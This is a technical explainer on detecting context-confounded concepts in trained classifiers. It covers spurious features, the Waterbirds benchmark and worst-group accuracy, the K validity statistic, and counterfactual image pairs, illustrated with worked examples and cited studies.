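# Detecting Context-Confounded Concepts in Learned Representations Before Deployment

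## What is a context-confounded concept?

An image classifier learns from labelled photographs what a thing looks like. If the thing nearly always appears in the same surroundings, the classifier can learn the surroundings as part of the thing. It will then misjudge photographs that show the thing without those surroundings, or the surroundings without the thing. Developers have reason to look for these mistakes before releasing a model, but ordinary test scores are a poor way to find them.

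The best-known example comes from Google's *Inceptionism* (Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka, 2015), which started from an image of random noise and adjusted it little by little until a trained network scored it highly for a chosen class. The resulting pictures for "dumbbell" showed dumbbells with muscular arms attached. Mordvintsev, Olah and Tyka guessed at the cause: "Maybe it's never been shown a dumbbell without an arm holding it." They did not report a count of the training photographs, whether an arm alone would produce the label, or whether a dumbbell lying on the floor would lose it. The pictures suggest that the network had associated arms with dumbbells, but they don't show how often this would have caused errors on real photographs.

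Suppose a company trains a network to sort photographs into classes such as "violin", and most of the violin photographs show a player's hands on the instrument. For each photograph, the network computes numbers called activations, layer by layer, and then outputs a score for every class. The activations of one layer are that layer's representation of the photograph. A concept is what the model treats as one kind of thing, as seen in the inputs that trigger a given output or internal feature. The network's violin concept is therefore whatever raises its violin score, regardless of what the company meant by the word.

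Context is anything that often accompanies the thing a concept should pick out but is not part of it. For a violin, this includes the player's hands, and perhaps a music stand or black concert dress. A context-confounded concept has absorbed some of that context. Either the context alone raises the concept's score, so that a picture of clapping hands scores as a violin, or the lack of context lowers it, so that a violin in a shop window scores too low. A spurious feature is one that the model uses and that predicts the label in the training data, but is not what the label means. Hands are a spurious feature of the violin class only if the model uses them. The same fault occurs in text. *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* (Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun, 2024) mentions hate-speech detectors that respond to a writer's dialect.

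Detection methods can be graded by their recall and precision. Recall is the share of the confounds present that a method finds, and precision is the share of the confounds it reports that are real. If the violin class has absorbed hands, music stands, concert dress and stage lighting, and a method reports hands, music stands and wooden floors, its recall is two out of four and its precision is two out of three. Precision is easier to measure because an auditor can test each reported confound. Measuring recall requires a full list of what the model has absorbed, which nobody has for a network trained on ordinary photographs.

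### Correlated, spurious and harmful features

Neuhaus, Augustin and colleagues (2022), in *Spurious Features Everywhere*, use sets to define when a feature is correlated with a class. They worked on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Let C be the set of all images that contain an object of a given class, and S the set of all images that contain a given feature, such as a bird feeder. The feature is correlated with the class when both C ∩ S and S \ C are non-empty, meaning that some images show the object with the feature and others show the feature without the object. Taken literally, this condition is very weak, since almost any feature appears in at least one image with a violin and at least one without. The definition therefore depends mostly on their added explanation that the feature occurs frequently with the object but does not imply it.

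A correlated feature becomes spurious when the classifier learns it as a feature of the class. It becomes harmful when it is enough to trigger the class in an image that contains no object of that class. For example, a bird feeder is visible in about 15% of the hummingbird training photographs, and part of one in another 15%. That was enough for four different ImageNet models to label photographs of feeders without any hummingbird as "hummingbird". A context can therefore be harmful even when most of the training photographs for a class lack it.

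Harmful features come in two types. In a spurious class extension, the classifier predicts the class on C ∪ S when it should do so only on C. For example, models label empty feeders as hummingbirds, graffiti as a freight car, and eucalyptus leaves as a koala. In a spurious shared feature, two classes both contain the feature, but one has more training images of it, and the classifier also assigns that class to images of the other. Water jets appear with both fireboats and fountains, but more often with fireboats, so the models label many fountains as fireboats. In the invented example, labelling clapping hands "violin" would be a class extension, and labelling a guitarist "violin" would be a shared feature. One context can produce both errors. The models that label empty feeders as hummingbirds also give that label to bees on a feeder, although "bee" is an ImageNet class.

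Some types are easier to notice than others. Mislabelled fountains lower the test score because the test set contains fountains. Empty bird feeders belong to no class in the set, so an ordinary test would not normally include them. Neuhaus and colleagues point out that a class extension may be noticed only after release, but they found 322 harmful features in 233 of the classes by having people inspect pictures of what a network had learned.

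"Harmful" in their sense is narrower than "context-confounded" because it requires the context alone to be enough for the network to detect the concept. A network that recognizes violins in players' hands but misses them on tables may never mistake empty hands for a violin, but its concept of a violin still depends on context.

### When the use of context is legitimate

People also use context, often rightly. In *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024) show a picture in which the owners in the background identify a particular dog. They also show a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow wrongly suggests a snow leopard. In *How Far Is Too Far?* (2026), cutting objects out and placing them on plain or noise backgrounds lowered recognition by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Some of that drop may come from the strangeness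 of a cut-out on a blank background, which the figures do not separate from the loss of useful context. When the object was removed and only the background remained, six models still ranked the right class first 13.3% of the time on average.

In statistics, a spurious correlation is one that is not causal. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, show that this definition does not help much in deciding which correlations are bad, because a non-causal correlation can still be useful for prediction. For example, the height of the tides correlates with the brightness of the night because both depend on the moon, so a forecaster could predict one from the other quite well even though neither causes the other. Few machine learning researchers use the causal definition; it appeared in 12 of the 287 papers that Bell and Wang read. The most common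 objection to a correlation, in 126 papers, was that it fails on new data. In addition, 104 papers objected that it is irrelevant to the task, 80 that it does harm, and 53 that a human would not use it (some papers raised more than one of these objections).

Whether the hands in the violin photographs are spurious therefore depends on the concept's intended use, not on the photographs alone. Hands on an instrument are fair evidence for a service that finds concert pictures, but a model that relies on them will fail for an auction house that photographs instruments on a table. An auditor has to know the intended use before counting anything as a confound, so precision also depends on that use.

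### Where the confounding can sit

Confounding can occur in the model's decision, in its internal features, or in the tool an auditor uses to examine the model. Finding it in one of these places is only weak evidence about whether it is present in the others.

In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) give a clear case in which only the network's decision was at fault. They trained a network to tell waterbirds from landbirds on artificial images in which every waterbird stood before water and every landbird before land. On test images that mixed birds and backgrounds, its accuracy on the worst combination was 38.4%. When they replaced the backgrounds with plain grey, the same network reached 94%, against 95.5% for one trained on grey backgrounds. The network had good features for birds, but its last layer gave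 the background more weight. Those features may have come from pretraining on ImageNet, though Kirichenko and colleagues report similar results on other data without it.

In pathology, a model's internal features carry the context. Laboratories stain and scan tissue differently, so a microscope image bears traces of the medical center that made it. In *Current Pathology Foundation Models are unrobust to Medical Center Differences*, de Jong, Marcus and Teuwen (2025) examined ten foundation models, general-purpose networks whose representations other developers use to build diagnostic tools. For each image, they took the 50 others with the most similar representations and counted how many shared its cancer type and how many shared its medical center. They then divided the cancer-type total by the medical-center total. Only Virchow2 had a ratio above 1, and its ratio was just 1.2. *PANDA-PLUS-Bench*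 (2025) reports that Kömen and colleagues later tested 20 such models and found none fully robust to differences between medical centers.

That measurement does not involve diagnosis, so it cannot show that patients would get wrong answers. In *Do Center Biases Propagate?*, Carretero, Meseguer and colleagues (2026) trained diagnostic classifiers on the fixed features of six pathology models. They raised the association between center and diagnosis in the training slides from none to complete, while the test slides had no such association. In most of their set-ups, accuracy fell considerably as the association grew. However, classifiers built on two of the models, CONCH and KEEP, lost little accuracy on a breast-cancer dataset even when the association was strong. Confounded features therefore make a confounded decision more likely, but not certain.

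A confound is easiest to overlook when it is in the auditor's own probe. A linear probe is a simple classifier that the auditor trains to read a concept from a layer's activations, using their own set of examples, the auditing dataset. If the violin pictures in that dataset also show hands, the probe may pick up the network's response to hands and label it "violin". The auditor could then report a confound in a sound model or miss one in a confounded model. *ICON decomposition* (2026) cites an example from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits in which beards and neckties occur almost only on men. The concept vectors for beards and neckties, the directions in activation space that stand for each concept, were nearly the same, and pushing an image generator along the "necktie" direction also added facial hair. A probe can even succeed on activations that have no causal connection to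 the output, as *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) warns, so its success does not show that the model uses the concept.

### Why training produces it

A small calculation shows how a training procedure that works exactly as designed can produce the fault. Let the label y be +1 for photographs with a violin and −1 for those without, in equal numbers. The model receives two cues. The object cue is x = y + e, where e is random noise with mean zero and variance v, which is larger when the instrument is more often small, blurred or half hidden. The context cue c is +1 if hands are visible and −1 if not, and it agrees with y in 95% of the photographs. The model's score is ax + bc, and least squares chooses the weights a and b to minimize the average of (y − ax − bc)².

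Five averages are all that the solution needs. The average of xy is 1, that of x² is 1 + v, that of c² is 1, and that of cy is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.9. The average of xc is also 0.9, provided the noise has nothing to do with the hands. Setting the derivatives with respect to a and b to zero gives two equations:

(1 + v)a + 0.9b = 1

0.9a + b = 0.9

The second says that b = 0.9(1 − a). Putting this into the first leaves (0.19 + v)a = 0.19, and so

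a = 0.19 / (0.19 + v)

b = 0.9v / (0.19 + v)

The table shows the result for three amounts of noise. The percentages hold if the noise is normally distributed and the model answers "violin" whenever the score is positive.

| Noise variance v | Weight on violin | Weight on hands | Accuracy on similar photos | "Hands, no violin" cases wrong | Accuracy from the violin cue alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
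| 0 | 1 | 0 | 100% | 0% | 100% |
| 0.211 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 97.5% | 50% | 98.5% |
| 1 | 0.16 | 0.76 | 95% | over 99.9% | 84% |

With v = 1, the hand cue outweighs the violin cue so heavily that the noise would have to exceed 3.7 standard deviations to make the model's answer go against the hand cue. The model is effectively detecting hands, so it is right in the 95% of cases where hands and violin agree and wrong in nearly all the others. The middle row is perhaps more worrying, because least squares still gives the two cues equal weight even though the violin cue alone would be right 98.5% of the time, more often than the hand cue.

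Squared error exaggerates the effect somewhat. At v = 1, logistic regression, which is closer to how most classifiers learn, would weight violin and hands in the ratio 2 to 2.94. It would reach 96% accuracy and still get about 68% of the "hands, no violin" cases wrong. No classifier with these two cues can do better on photographs of this kind, because those weights match the true odds. In this set-up, relying on the hands is the correct answer to the problem the company posed, which was to predict labels in this collection. *Freeze then Train* (2022) reports a related result for a two-layer linear network, in which training picks up the object's features only if they are much less noisy than the context's.

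In the first row, where the view of the violin is perfectly clear, the hands get no weight. This result does not carry over to the usual way of training, as Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) show in *Don't blame Dataset Shift!*. They built artificial data in which one cue always gave the right label and a shortcut gave it 90% of the time. The shortcut's values were ten times as large as the perfect cue's, and another 298 inputs contained only noise. A linear classifier trained on 1,000 examples classified all of them correctly. On new data where the perfect cue still always gave the right label but the shortcut did so only 10% of the time, its accuracy fell below 40%.

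This happens because gradient descent, once it has separated the training examples, drifts towards the smallest weights that keep every example at a set distance from the boundary. A shortcut with large values needs only a small weight, so using it for the 90% keeps the weights small, and the noise inputs let the classifier memorize the rest. Puli and colleagues prove this for shortcuts that are strong and large enough, given enough noise inputs, and they saw the same dependence in neural networks. A prominent context can therefore become part of a concept even when the object alone would have been enough.

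Another cause is simplicity bias, the tendency of trained networks to settle on simple functions when more complicated ones would fit as well. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a 2020 experiment in which Shah and colleagues showed an extreme form of it. Each image joined a handwritten 0 or 1 to a photograph of a car or a truck, and either half was enough to determine the label. Every network they trained relied on the digit alone, and swapping the photographs did not change the predictions. When Kirichenko and colleagues repeated the experiment with digits that matched the label in 99% or 95% of the training images, the networks did learn the harder half, the photograph, well. Networks seem to ignore the object completely only when the context always matches the label in training.

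*A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) examines how much data a learner needs to get past a simple context. It treats learning as compression, in which the learner favors the rule with the smallest total number of bits. That total is the bits needed to describe the rule, plus the extra bits its errors add over all the training examples. A simple rule takes fewer bits to describe but adds slightly more for each photograph. If a rule for violins took 10,000 more bits to describe than a rule for hands and saved 0.2 bits per photograph (both figures are invented), the learner would switch to the violin rule at 50,000 photographs.

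The same reasoning predicts that more data can do harm. Some contexts are complicated but highly predictive, such as a large set of watermarks that reveal where each image came from, and learning them is worthwhile only when there are many examples. In experiments with colored and watermarked digits, the networks switched from one feature to another as the theory predicted. Adding more photographs from the same source therefore doesn't reliably fix the problem.

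### Why an ordinary test misses it

Developers usually set aside part of the collection for testing before they train, so the test photographs have the same patterns as the training photographs. In the example with v = 1, hands agree with the label in 95% of the test set too, so the confounded model scores 95%, while a rule based only on the violin would score 84%. A developer who chose between the two by test score would pick the confounded model. The cases that would expose the fault, hands without a violin, make up only 2.5% of the test set, so they have little effect on the overall score.

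In a real case, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, trained a network on chest X-rays from two sources, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). They measured it by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia gets a higher score than one without. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. The network's AUC was 0.931 on held-out X-rays from the same two sources, but 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana, a source not used in training.

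The difference arose largely because 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays were labeled as pneumonia, compared with 1.2% of the NIH's. Ranking patients by hospital, without looking at the lungs, therefore gave an AUC of 0.861. Within each source the network did much less well, with an AUC of 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at the NIH. It did about as well in Indiana, where it could no longer gain from telling the two hospitals apart.

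The hospitals were easy to tell apart. A second network, trained to identify where an X-ray was taken, was correct for more than 99.9% of those from Mount Sinai and the NIH. Heatmaps of this network highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image, and most other regions also helped identify the hospital. The heatmaps show that the token was available as a cue, but not whether the pneumonia network used it, although later accounts, including that of Kirichenko and colleagues, say that it did.

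A further experiment gives stronger evidence that the pneumonia networks used the hospital to make their predictions. Zech and colleagues assembled training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH, that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were divided between the two. With equal pneumonia rates, the AUC was 0.739 on test data from the same two sources and 0.732 on data from Indiana. With rates of 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the same two sources and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana's figures are imprecise because it had only 39 pneumonia cases, but the two scores moved in opposite directions. A developer with data only from Mount Sinai and the NIH would have seen the improvement but not the decline.

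Data from another source will not expose a confound that is also present there. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, found that networks for detecting COVID-19 lost half their performance on outside X-rays. Some of the remaining performance may also have been spurious, because patient positioning differed between positive and negative cases in both datasets. Zech and colleagues give a clearer example, the chest tube that doctors insert to treat a collapsed lung. A network that relies on the tube to detect the condition could do well at any hospital and still miss untreated patients.

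A model can also fail an outside test for reasons that the test doesn't reveal. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) tested a network trained on NIH X-rays on images from Stanford. Its average AUC fell only from 0.857 to 0.824, but at the cut-off scores chosen on NIH data, the share of edema cases (fluid in the lungs) it caught fell from 42.4% to 0.8%. Either an absorbed context or a general shift in the scores on another hospital's images could cause such a drop.

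## What does the Waterbirds benchmark measure?

Zech and colleagues knew which hospital each X-ray came from, so they could show that their pneumonia networks relied on the hospital. Benchmarks for spurious features provide this kind of information in advance. Every image has one label for the object and another for a context that usually accompanies it, so anyone can check how a model performs when the usual pairing is broken. Waterbirds is a popular benchmark of this type. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) built it to compare training methods, not to find confounds.

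### Construction and group sizes

The birds come from Caltech-UCSD Birds-200-2011 (CUB), a collection of photographs of 200 bird species with a mask marking each bird's pixels. Sagawa and colleagues labeled a species "waterbird" if it was a seabird, such as a gull, puffin or tern, or a waterfowl, such as a mallard or grebe, and "landbird" otherwise. They cut out each bird along its mask and pasted it onto a scene from Places, another photograph collection. The water scenes show oceans or natural lakes, and the land scenes show bamboo or broadleaf forests. A model has to tell waterbirds from landbirds, so the scene behind the bird is context.

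In the training set, 95% of the birds in each class have their usual background. This gives four groups with a total of 4,795 images:

| | Land background | Water background |
|---|---|---|
| Landbirds | 3,498 | 184 |
| Waterbirds | 56 | 1,057 |

The other two sets have 1,199 images for validation and 5,794 for testing, according to *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023). Sagawa and colleagues made the images themselves, which let them place half of each class on land and half on water in both sets. If the test set had the training proportions, it would contain only about 68 waterbirds on land, and an accuracy of 60% measured on 68 images has a standard error of about six percentage points.

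### Worst-group accuracy

A model can misclassify every waterbird on land and lose very little average accuracy. Only 56 of the 4,795 training images (1.17%) show waterbirds on land, so a model that got everything else right would still score 98.8% on data with the same proportions. Even a model that ignored the birds and classified the backgrounds would score 95%, because bird and background disagree in only 240 images, the 56 waterbirds on land and 184 landbirds on water.

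Worst-group accuracy exposes both models. Each combination of class and context is a group g, and the measure is the accuracy in the group where the model does worst:

worst-group accuracy = min over g of P(predicted label = true label | image belongs to g)

*Just Train Twice* (Liu, Haghgoo and colleagues, 2021) expresses the same quantity as an error rate, the highest in any group. Both models above have a worst-group accuracy of zero.

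Real networks fall between these extremes. In 2019, Sagawa and colleagues took a standard image network, a ResNet-50 pretrained on ImageNet, and trained it on Waterbirds in the usual way, by minimizing average error. On test images, its accuracy was 97.3% on average and 60.0% in its worst group. On the training images, its accuracy was 100% in every group, including the 56 waterbirds on land, so the problem could not be detected from training accuracy.

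Sagawa and colleagues calculated the 97.3% average by weighting each group's accuracy by that group's share of the training data, although the test set is balanced. *Distributionally Robust Post-hoc Classifiers under Prior Shifts* (2023) reports an ordinarily trained model that averaged 98.1% with the training weights but 88.1% with equal weights for all four groups. Its accuracy in the worst group was 70.7%.

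The worst-group score also depends on how long a developer trains the network and how strongly training penalizes large weights. When Sagawa and colleagues stopped ordinary training after one pass through the data, worst-group accuracy was 6.7%. With a strong penalty on large weights, it was 21.3%. Average accuracy stayed above 93% in both cases. Networks trained on the same images with the same correlation can therefore get very different scores, so a figure such as 60% describes one trained model rather than the dataset.

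Sagawa and colleagues also introduced Group DRO (group distributionally robust optimization), a training method that minimizes error in the worst group instead of average error. With the strong penalty, it raised worst-group accuracy from 21.3% to 84.6%. The method requires a background label for every training image, so it can only correct for a context the developer has already identified.

The same comparison on CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, uses hair color as the class and gender as the context. Only 1,387 of the 162,770 training images show blond men. Ordinary training gave 94.8% accuracy on average and 41.1% in the worst group. This result is harder to interpret than the Waterbirds result because CelebA's photographs are natural, and blond men may differ from blond women in hair length, styling or lighting as well as gender. In Waterbirds, the same kinds of birds appear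 on both backgrounds, so an accuracy gap between waterbirds on water and waterbirds on land is good evidence that the background matters.

### Does a low score mean that context is to blame?

Bell and colleagues examined whether benchmarks of this kind measure what they are supposed to, using published worst-group scores for 22 training methods. If two benchmarks both measure how well a method overcomes spurious features, they should rank the methods similarly. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and were negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, a collection of animals, plants and objects in contexts such as grass, rock, water and dim light. The last-layer retraining method of Kirichenko and colleagues ranked first on Waterbirds and second to last on NICO++.

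They proposed three tests for a valid benchmark. First, ordinary training should fail on it, meaning that accuracy should differ clearly between groups. They measured this by the standard deviation of the group accuracies. Second, the benchmark should distinguish between training methods, which they measured by the standard deviation of the methods' worst-group scores. Third, it should agree most with benchmarks that pose a similar difficulty, a property called convergent validity.

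Judging which benchmarks are similar requires a measure of how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious feature. This measure should depend on how often the context and the class occur together, how easily the model can learn the context, and how hard the class itself is to learn. Mutual information, a common measure of how much one label reveals about another, captures only the first. Replacing all the backgrounds with random noise would leave it unchanged, even though the model could no longer use the backgrounds to predict the class.

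Their statistic, K, compares two models on the worst group of the test set. One has ordinary training (M_ERM, for empirical risk minimization). The other has the same design, but each training image counts in inverse proportion to the size of its group (M_RW, for reweighting). In Waterbirds, one waterbird on land then counts as much as 62 landbirds on land. If X stands for the images in the worst group and Y for their true labels, then

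K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ]

K is zero when reweighting makes no difference and large when it helps a lot. With natural logarithms, K for a single photograph would be about 1.32 if the ordinary model gave the right label a probability of 0.20 and the reweighted model gave it 0.75.

K changed as intended when Bell and colleagues altered the images. It rose when they strengthened the correlation between bird and background, and when they added noise to the birds, which made the background more useful. It fell when they added noise to the backgrounds or replaced them with plain grey. Calculating K with Group DRO instead of reweighting gave almost the same values (a correlation of 0.97).

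The table gives their results for seven benchmarks. Higher numbers are better in the last three columns.

| Benchmark | K | Spread between groups | Spread between methods | Convergent validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 1.32 | 12.65 | 5.31 | 0.41 |
| Citybirds | 1.32 | 15.57 | 11.01 | 0.41 |
| CelebA | 2.39 | 23.61 | 13.90 | 0.34 |
| NICO++ | −0.47 | 11.14 | not given | not given |
| ImageNetBG | −0.01 | 0.65 | 2.16 | 0.03 |
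| Animals vs. Plants | 0.22 | 6.47 | 2.96 | −0.01 |
| MultiNLI | −0.15 | 10.81 | 10.89 | −0.04 |

Waterbirds and Citybirds tie for the highest convergent validity, although Waterbirds separates the methods less sharply than several other benchmarks. Some of this validity may come from the similarity between the two. Bell and colleagues made Citybirds as a copy of Waterbirds with urban and rural backgrounds, so each is scored partly on its agreement with a near copy of itself.

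The value of K for NICO++ helps explain the disagreement with Waterbirds. The published methods averaged a worst-group accuracy of 37.8% on NICO++ and 78.4% on Waterbirds. The lower score on NICO++ does not necessarily reflect a more serious confound. Its K is negative, which means that reweighting made the correct labels in the worst group less probable. The worst groups in NICO++ are probably difficult for other reasons, such as dim light. A low K could also mean that reweighting failed to stop the model from using the context, which is a real possibility in very small groups. In either case, a low worst-group score is not enough to show that a model has absorbed a context.

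Animals vs. Plants, which Bell and colleagues designed as a control, supports the same conclusion. Its photographs come from Asia and Europe, in groups of exactly the same sizes as those in Waterbirds. A linear classifier on a pretrained network's representations could not distinguish the continents, so a model had no context to exploit. Accuracy still varied between the groups, perhaps because one class has over three times as many training images as the other. The standard deviation was about half that of Waterbirds. Bell and colleagues count the control as passing the first two tests and failing only the third.

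ImageNetBG failed all three tests. It contains ImageNet photographs in nine broad classes, chosen to study reliance on backgrounds. The version that Bell and colleagues tested has no background labels, so its "groups" are the classes, and accuracy hardly varied between them. The failure therefore reflects how the images are labeled. Because they aren't grouped by background, a network could depend heavily on the backgrounds without any effect on the score.

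MultiNLI, a collection of sentence pairs in which words such as "never" tend to accompany contradictions, failed only the third test. This result is weaker than the others because K depends on the model, and Bell and colleagues warn against comparing K values from a text model with those from an image model.

One suggestion is for developers to calculate K for their own data and use the method that did best on the benchmark with the closest value. Choosing a method this way gave the best or joint best result on five of eight datasets, often by a small margin. It doesn't help with an unknown confound, because calculating K requires labels for the context.

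### Errors in the labels

Some of the birds are mislabeled. According to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (Jo, Kim and Chae, 2025), Asgari and colleagues discovered in 2022 that three species labeled "waterbird" are landbirds. These are probably the Eastern Towhee, the Western Meadowlark and the Western Wood Pewee, which a species list in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Evidence Misgrounding in Multimodal Knowledge Editing* (2026) still marks as "water". All three names contain "tern", and terns are on the list of seabirds, so an automatic search of the species names may well have caused the error.

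The three mislabeled species, out of 200, have a larger effect on waterbirds because waterbirds are the smaller class. At about 24 training images per species, about 72 of the 1,113 "waterbirds" would be landbirds, or 6.5%. A model that classified every bird by its real habitat would then score only 93% or 94% on waterbirds, whatever the background. When Jo and colleagues corrected the labels, Group DRO's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.6% to 94.1%. An error of this size matters because the scores of the best methods can differ by much less. *Distributionally Robust Optimization with Probabilistic Group* (Ghosal and Li, 2023), for example, reports 91.0% for its own method and 90.7% for Group DRO.

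The background labels are not entirely reliable either. Ghosal and Li show images in which both land and water are visible behind the bird, though the benchmark labels each image as only one. A model that correctly classifies a landbird on a wooded shore may be using the trees, even if the background is labeled "water". Bell and colleagues found that K becomes less able to detect the correlation as more context labels are wrong.

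### Newer pretrained models

A more basic problem is that some newer models may not have the fault that Waterbirds is meant to produce. Dhimoila, Picard and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Framework for Concept-Based Representational Similarity*, wanted to use it to test whether sparse autoencoders separate birds from backgrounds. They worked with three pretrained image models, DINOv2, ViT and SigLIP, and trained probes on the models' representations. Their planned score was

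(accuracy after removing background features − original accuracy) / (accuracy of a probe trained on balanced data − original accuracy)

The score is meaningful only if the original probe does clearly worse than the probe trained on balanced data. If the two differ by one percentage point, a chance error of half a point in the measured effect of removing the features shifts the score by 0.5. Dhimoila and colleagues found that the three models did "not seem to catch the spurious correlation in the first place", so the score was mostly noise and they dropped it.

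They report no accuracies for this and do not explain it. One likely reason is that large-scale pretraining had already given the models good features for birds. Another is that they trained only a probe on fixed representations, whereas Sagawa and colleagues trained a whole network on the skewed images. The observation is weak evidence about whether these models have learned to rely on other contexts, or whether they would learn to rely on this one if a developer retrained them fully. But an auditor who uses Waterbirds to test a detection method must first check that the model relies on the background, because if it doesn't, the method would be correct to find nothing.

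### Waterbirds as an answer key

Once that check is done, Waterbirds can be used to test detection methods, because the correct answer is known. The auditor trains a model that demonstrably relies on the background, runs a detection method without telling it about the background, and checks whether the method reports water or forest. A later section compares the scores of several automated search methods on this kind of test.

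Such a test measures recall very coarsely, because the answer key lists only one confound, which a method either finds or misses. Precision is even harder to measure. If a method reports that the model associates bamboo specifically with landbirds, the report may well be true, since bamboo forest is one of only two kinds of land scene. But the benchmark's labels don't distinguish bamboo forest from broadleaf forest, so the report shouldn't be counted as either a success or a false alarm without further tests.

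Worst-group accuracy has the same limitation, because it covers only the groups that someone has listed. Jo and colleagues showed this by changing the smallest group, waterbirds on land, so that it contained only waterfowl in training and only seabirds in the test. The worst-group accuracy of LISA, a training method that blends pairs of images, was 89.2% on the original benchmark but 79.1% on this version. The four groups had the same names in both versions, and nothing in the original score indicated the weakness.

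Adding more contexts quickly becomes impractical. With two classes, each further yes-or-no context doubles the number of groups, so ten contexts would make 2,048 groups, and the 5,794 test images would average fewer than three per group. People would also have to label all those contexts. In *Just Train Twice*, Liu and colleagues reduce this labeling by training one model, finding the training images it gets wrong, and giving those images more weight when training a second. Their method needs no context labels for the training images, but it does need them for a smaller validation set used to choose its settings, so someone still has to name the context.

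A list of suspected confounds can be useful even if it contains only something closely related to the real one. On CelebA, Sagawa and colleagues gave Group DRO the label "wearing lipstick" instead of gender, along with four distracting labels such as "eyeglasses" and "smiling". Worst-group accuracy for the original four groups was 78.9%, compared with 86.7% when the method had the gender labels and 37.8% with ordinary training. However, such related attributes make detection results harder to judge on CelebA than on Waterbirds. If a method reports lipstick or neckties, it is hard to say whether it has found the listed confound, a separate one, or only a correlation in the photographs. Bell and colleagues also argue that researchers should stop using CelebA as a benchmark because its two gender labels, assigned by outside annotators, reinforce views that could harm people who don't fit them.

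The program that generates Waterbirds may be more useful for work on detection than the standard images. Sagawa and colleagues released it with settings for the backgrounds and the group sizes, and Bell and colleagues used it to make Citybirds and to vary the strength of the correlation between bird type and background. An auditor could train models on data with correlations from 95% down to none and see when a detection method stops reporting that the model relies on the background. If the training data has no correlation, such a report is very likely a false alarm. The standard benchmark cannot reveal these false alarms because its training data always contains the correlation.

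## What do counterfactual images and texts show?

Waterbirds shows the same kinds of birds on both backgrounds. An auditor can apply the same idea to a finished model by changing the context on purpose and seeing what happens to the score. A counterfactual pair is two inputs that differ, as far as possible, only in whether the suspected context is present. If the violin score falls when an editor removes the player's hands and nothing else, the hands were raising it. The auditor doesn't need the training data to learn this. (A later section covers edits to a model's activations instead of its inputs.)

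### The two-by-two design

A full check for a context-confounded concept requires four kinds of picture: object and context, object only, context only, and neither. Suppose an auditor makes 200 pictures of each kind and gets these mean violin scores (the numbers are invented):

| | Hands | No hands |
|---|---|---|
| Violin | 0.97 | 0.62 |
| No violin | 0.55 | 0.02 |

The object effect is the average rise in score from adding a violin, and the context effect is the average rise from adding hands:

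object effect = ½ [(0.97 − 0.55) + (0.62 − 0.02)] = 0.51

context effect = ½ [(0.97 − 0.62) + (0.55 − 0.02)] = 0.44

The hands therefore matter almost as much as the violin. An ordinary test set would not reveal this, because most of its pictures show both or neither.

The averages hide the fact that adding hands raises the score by 0.53 when there is no violin but by only 0.35 when there is one. The smaller increase doesn't mean that the model relies less on hands when a violin is present, since a score of 0.62 can't rise by more than 0.38. Reporting all four means is safer, and different means matter to different users. The score of 0.62 for violins without hands is a problem for the auction house that photographs instruments on tables, and the 0.55 for hands without violins is a problem for anyone whose pictures include clapping hands. The "harmful" features of Neuhaus and colleagues concern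 only the context-only cell.

The "neither" cell is easy to skip, but without it the 0.55 has no baseline. A model that gave 0.50 to a picture of an empty chair would simply be quick to answer "violin". Mohammad and Younis (2026), in *Shift-Reliance Alignment*, built such a baseline into their test of vision-language models, which answer questions about images. They took 100 photographs from COCO, a collection with labeled objects, and erased every instance of one object while leaving the things that usually accompany it. They then asked each model whether the erased object was there, and asked the same about an unrelated object that was also absent:

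context reliance = P(wrong about the erased object) − P(wrong about the unrelated object)

Both questions are about the same edited picture, so a general tendency to answer "yes" largely cancels out. Reliance averaged 0.274 across 30 models.

### What an edit changes by accident

All of these calculations assume that only the context changed. Each way of making the data can break that assumption:

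| Method | Example | Possible accidental changes |
|---|---|---|
| Cut and paste | A violin cut out and placed on plain grey | Hard edges, odd size or lighting, an impossible position |
| Background swapping | A bird moved from a forest to a lake | Remains of the old bird or scene, unrelated details of the new scene |
| Generative editing | An image model removes the hands | A different-looking violin, the image model's general style |
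| Collecting real photographs | Violins photographed without players | Camera angle, lighting and location, which differ between shops and concerts |
| Minimal text pairs | A sentence reworded to avoid "never" | Length, tone, spelling, sometimes the meaning |

Real photographs, such as the Spurious ImageNet ones described in the next section, have the advantage of containing no traces of editing. But they are not true counterfactual pairs, because a photograph of a violin in a shop differs from one of a violin being played on stage in many ways besides whether a player's hands are visible.

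Mohammad and Younis measured two of these accidents. An object detector still found the erased object in 20 of their 100 edited pictures, perhaps from a shadow or an outline. Dropping those pictures hardly changed the ranking of the models, but it lowered average context reliance from 0.274 to 0.228, so the leftover traces had inflated the average by about a fifth. They also made placebo edits, which repainted object-sized patches of background without removing any object. On the two small models they tried, these edits moved the log-odds of the answer by 0.32 to 0.41, about a tenth of the 2.8 to 3.8 shift from erasing the object.

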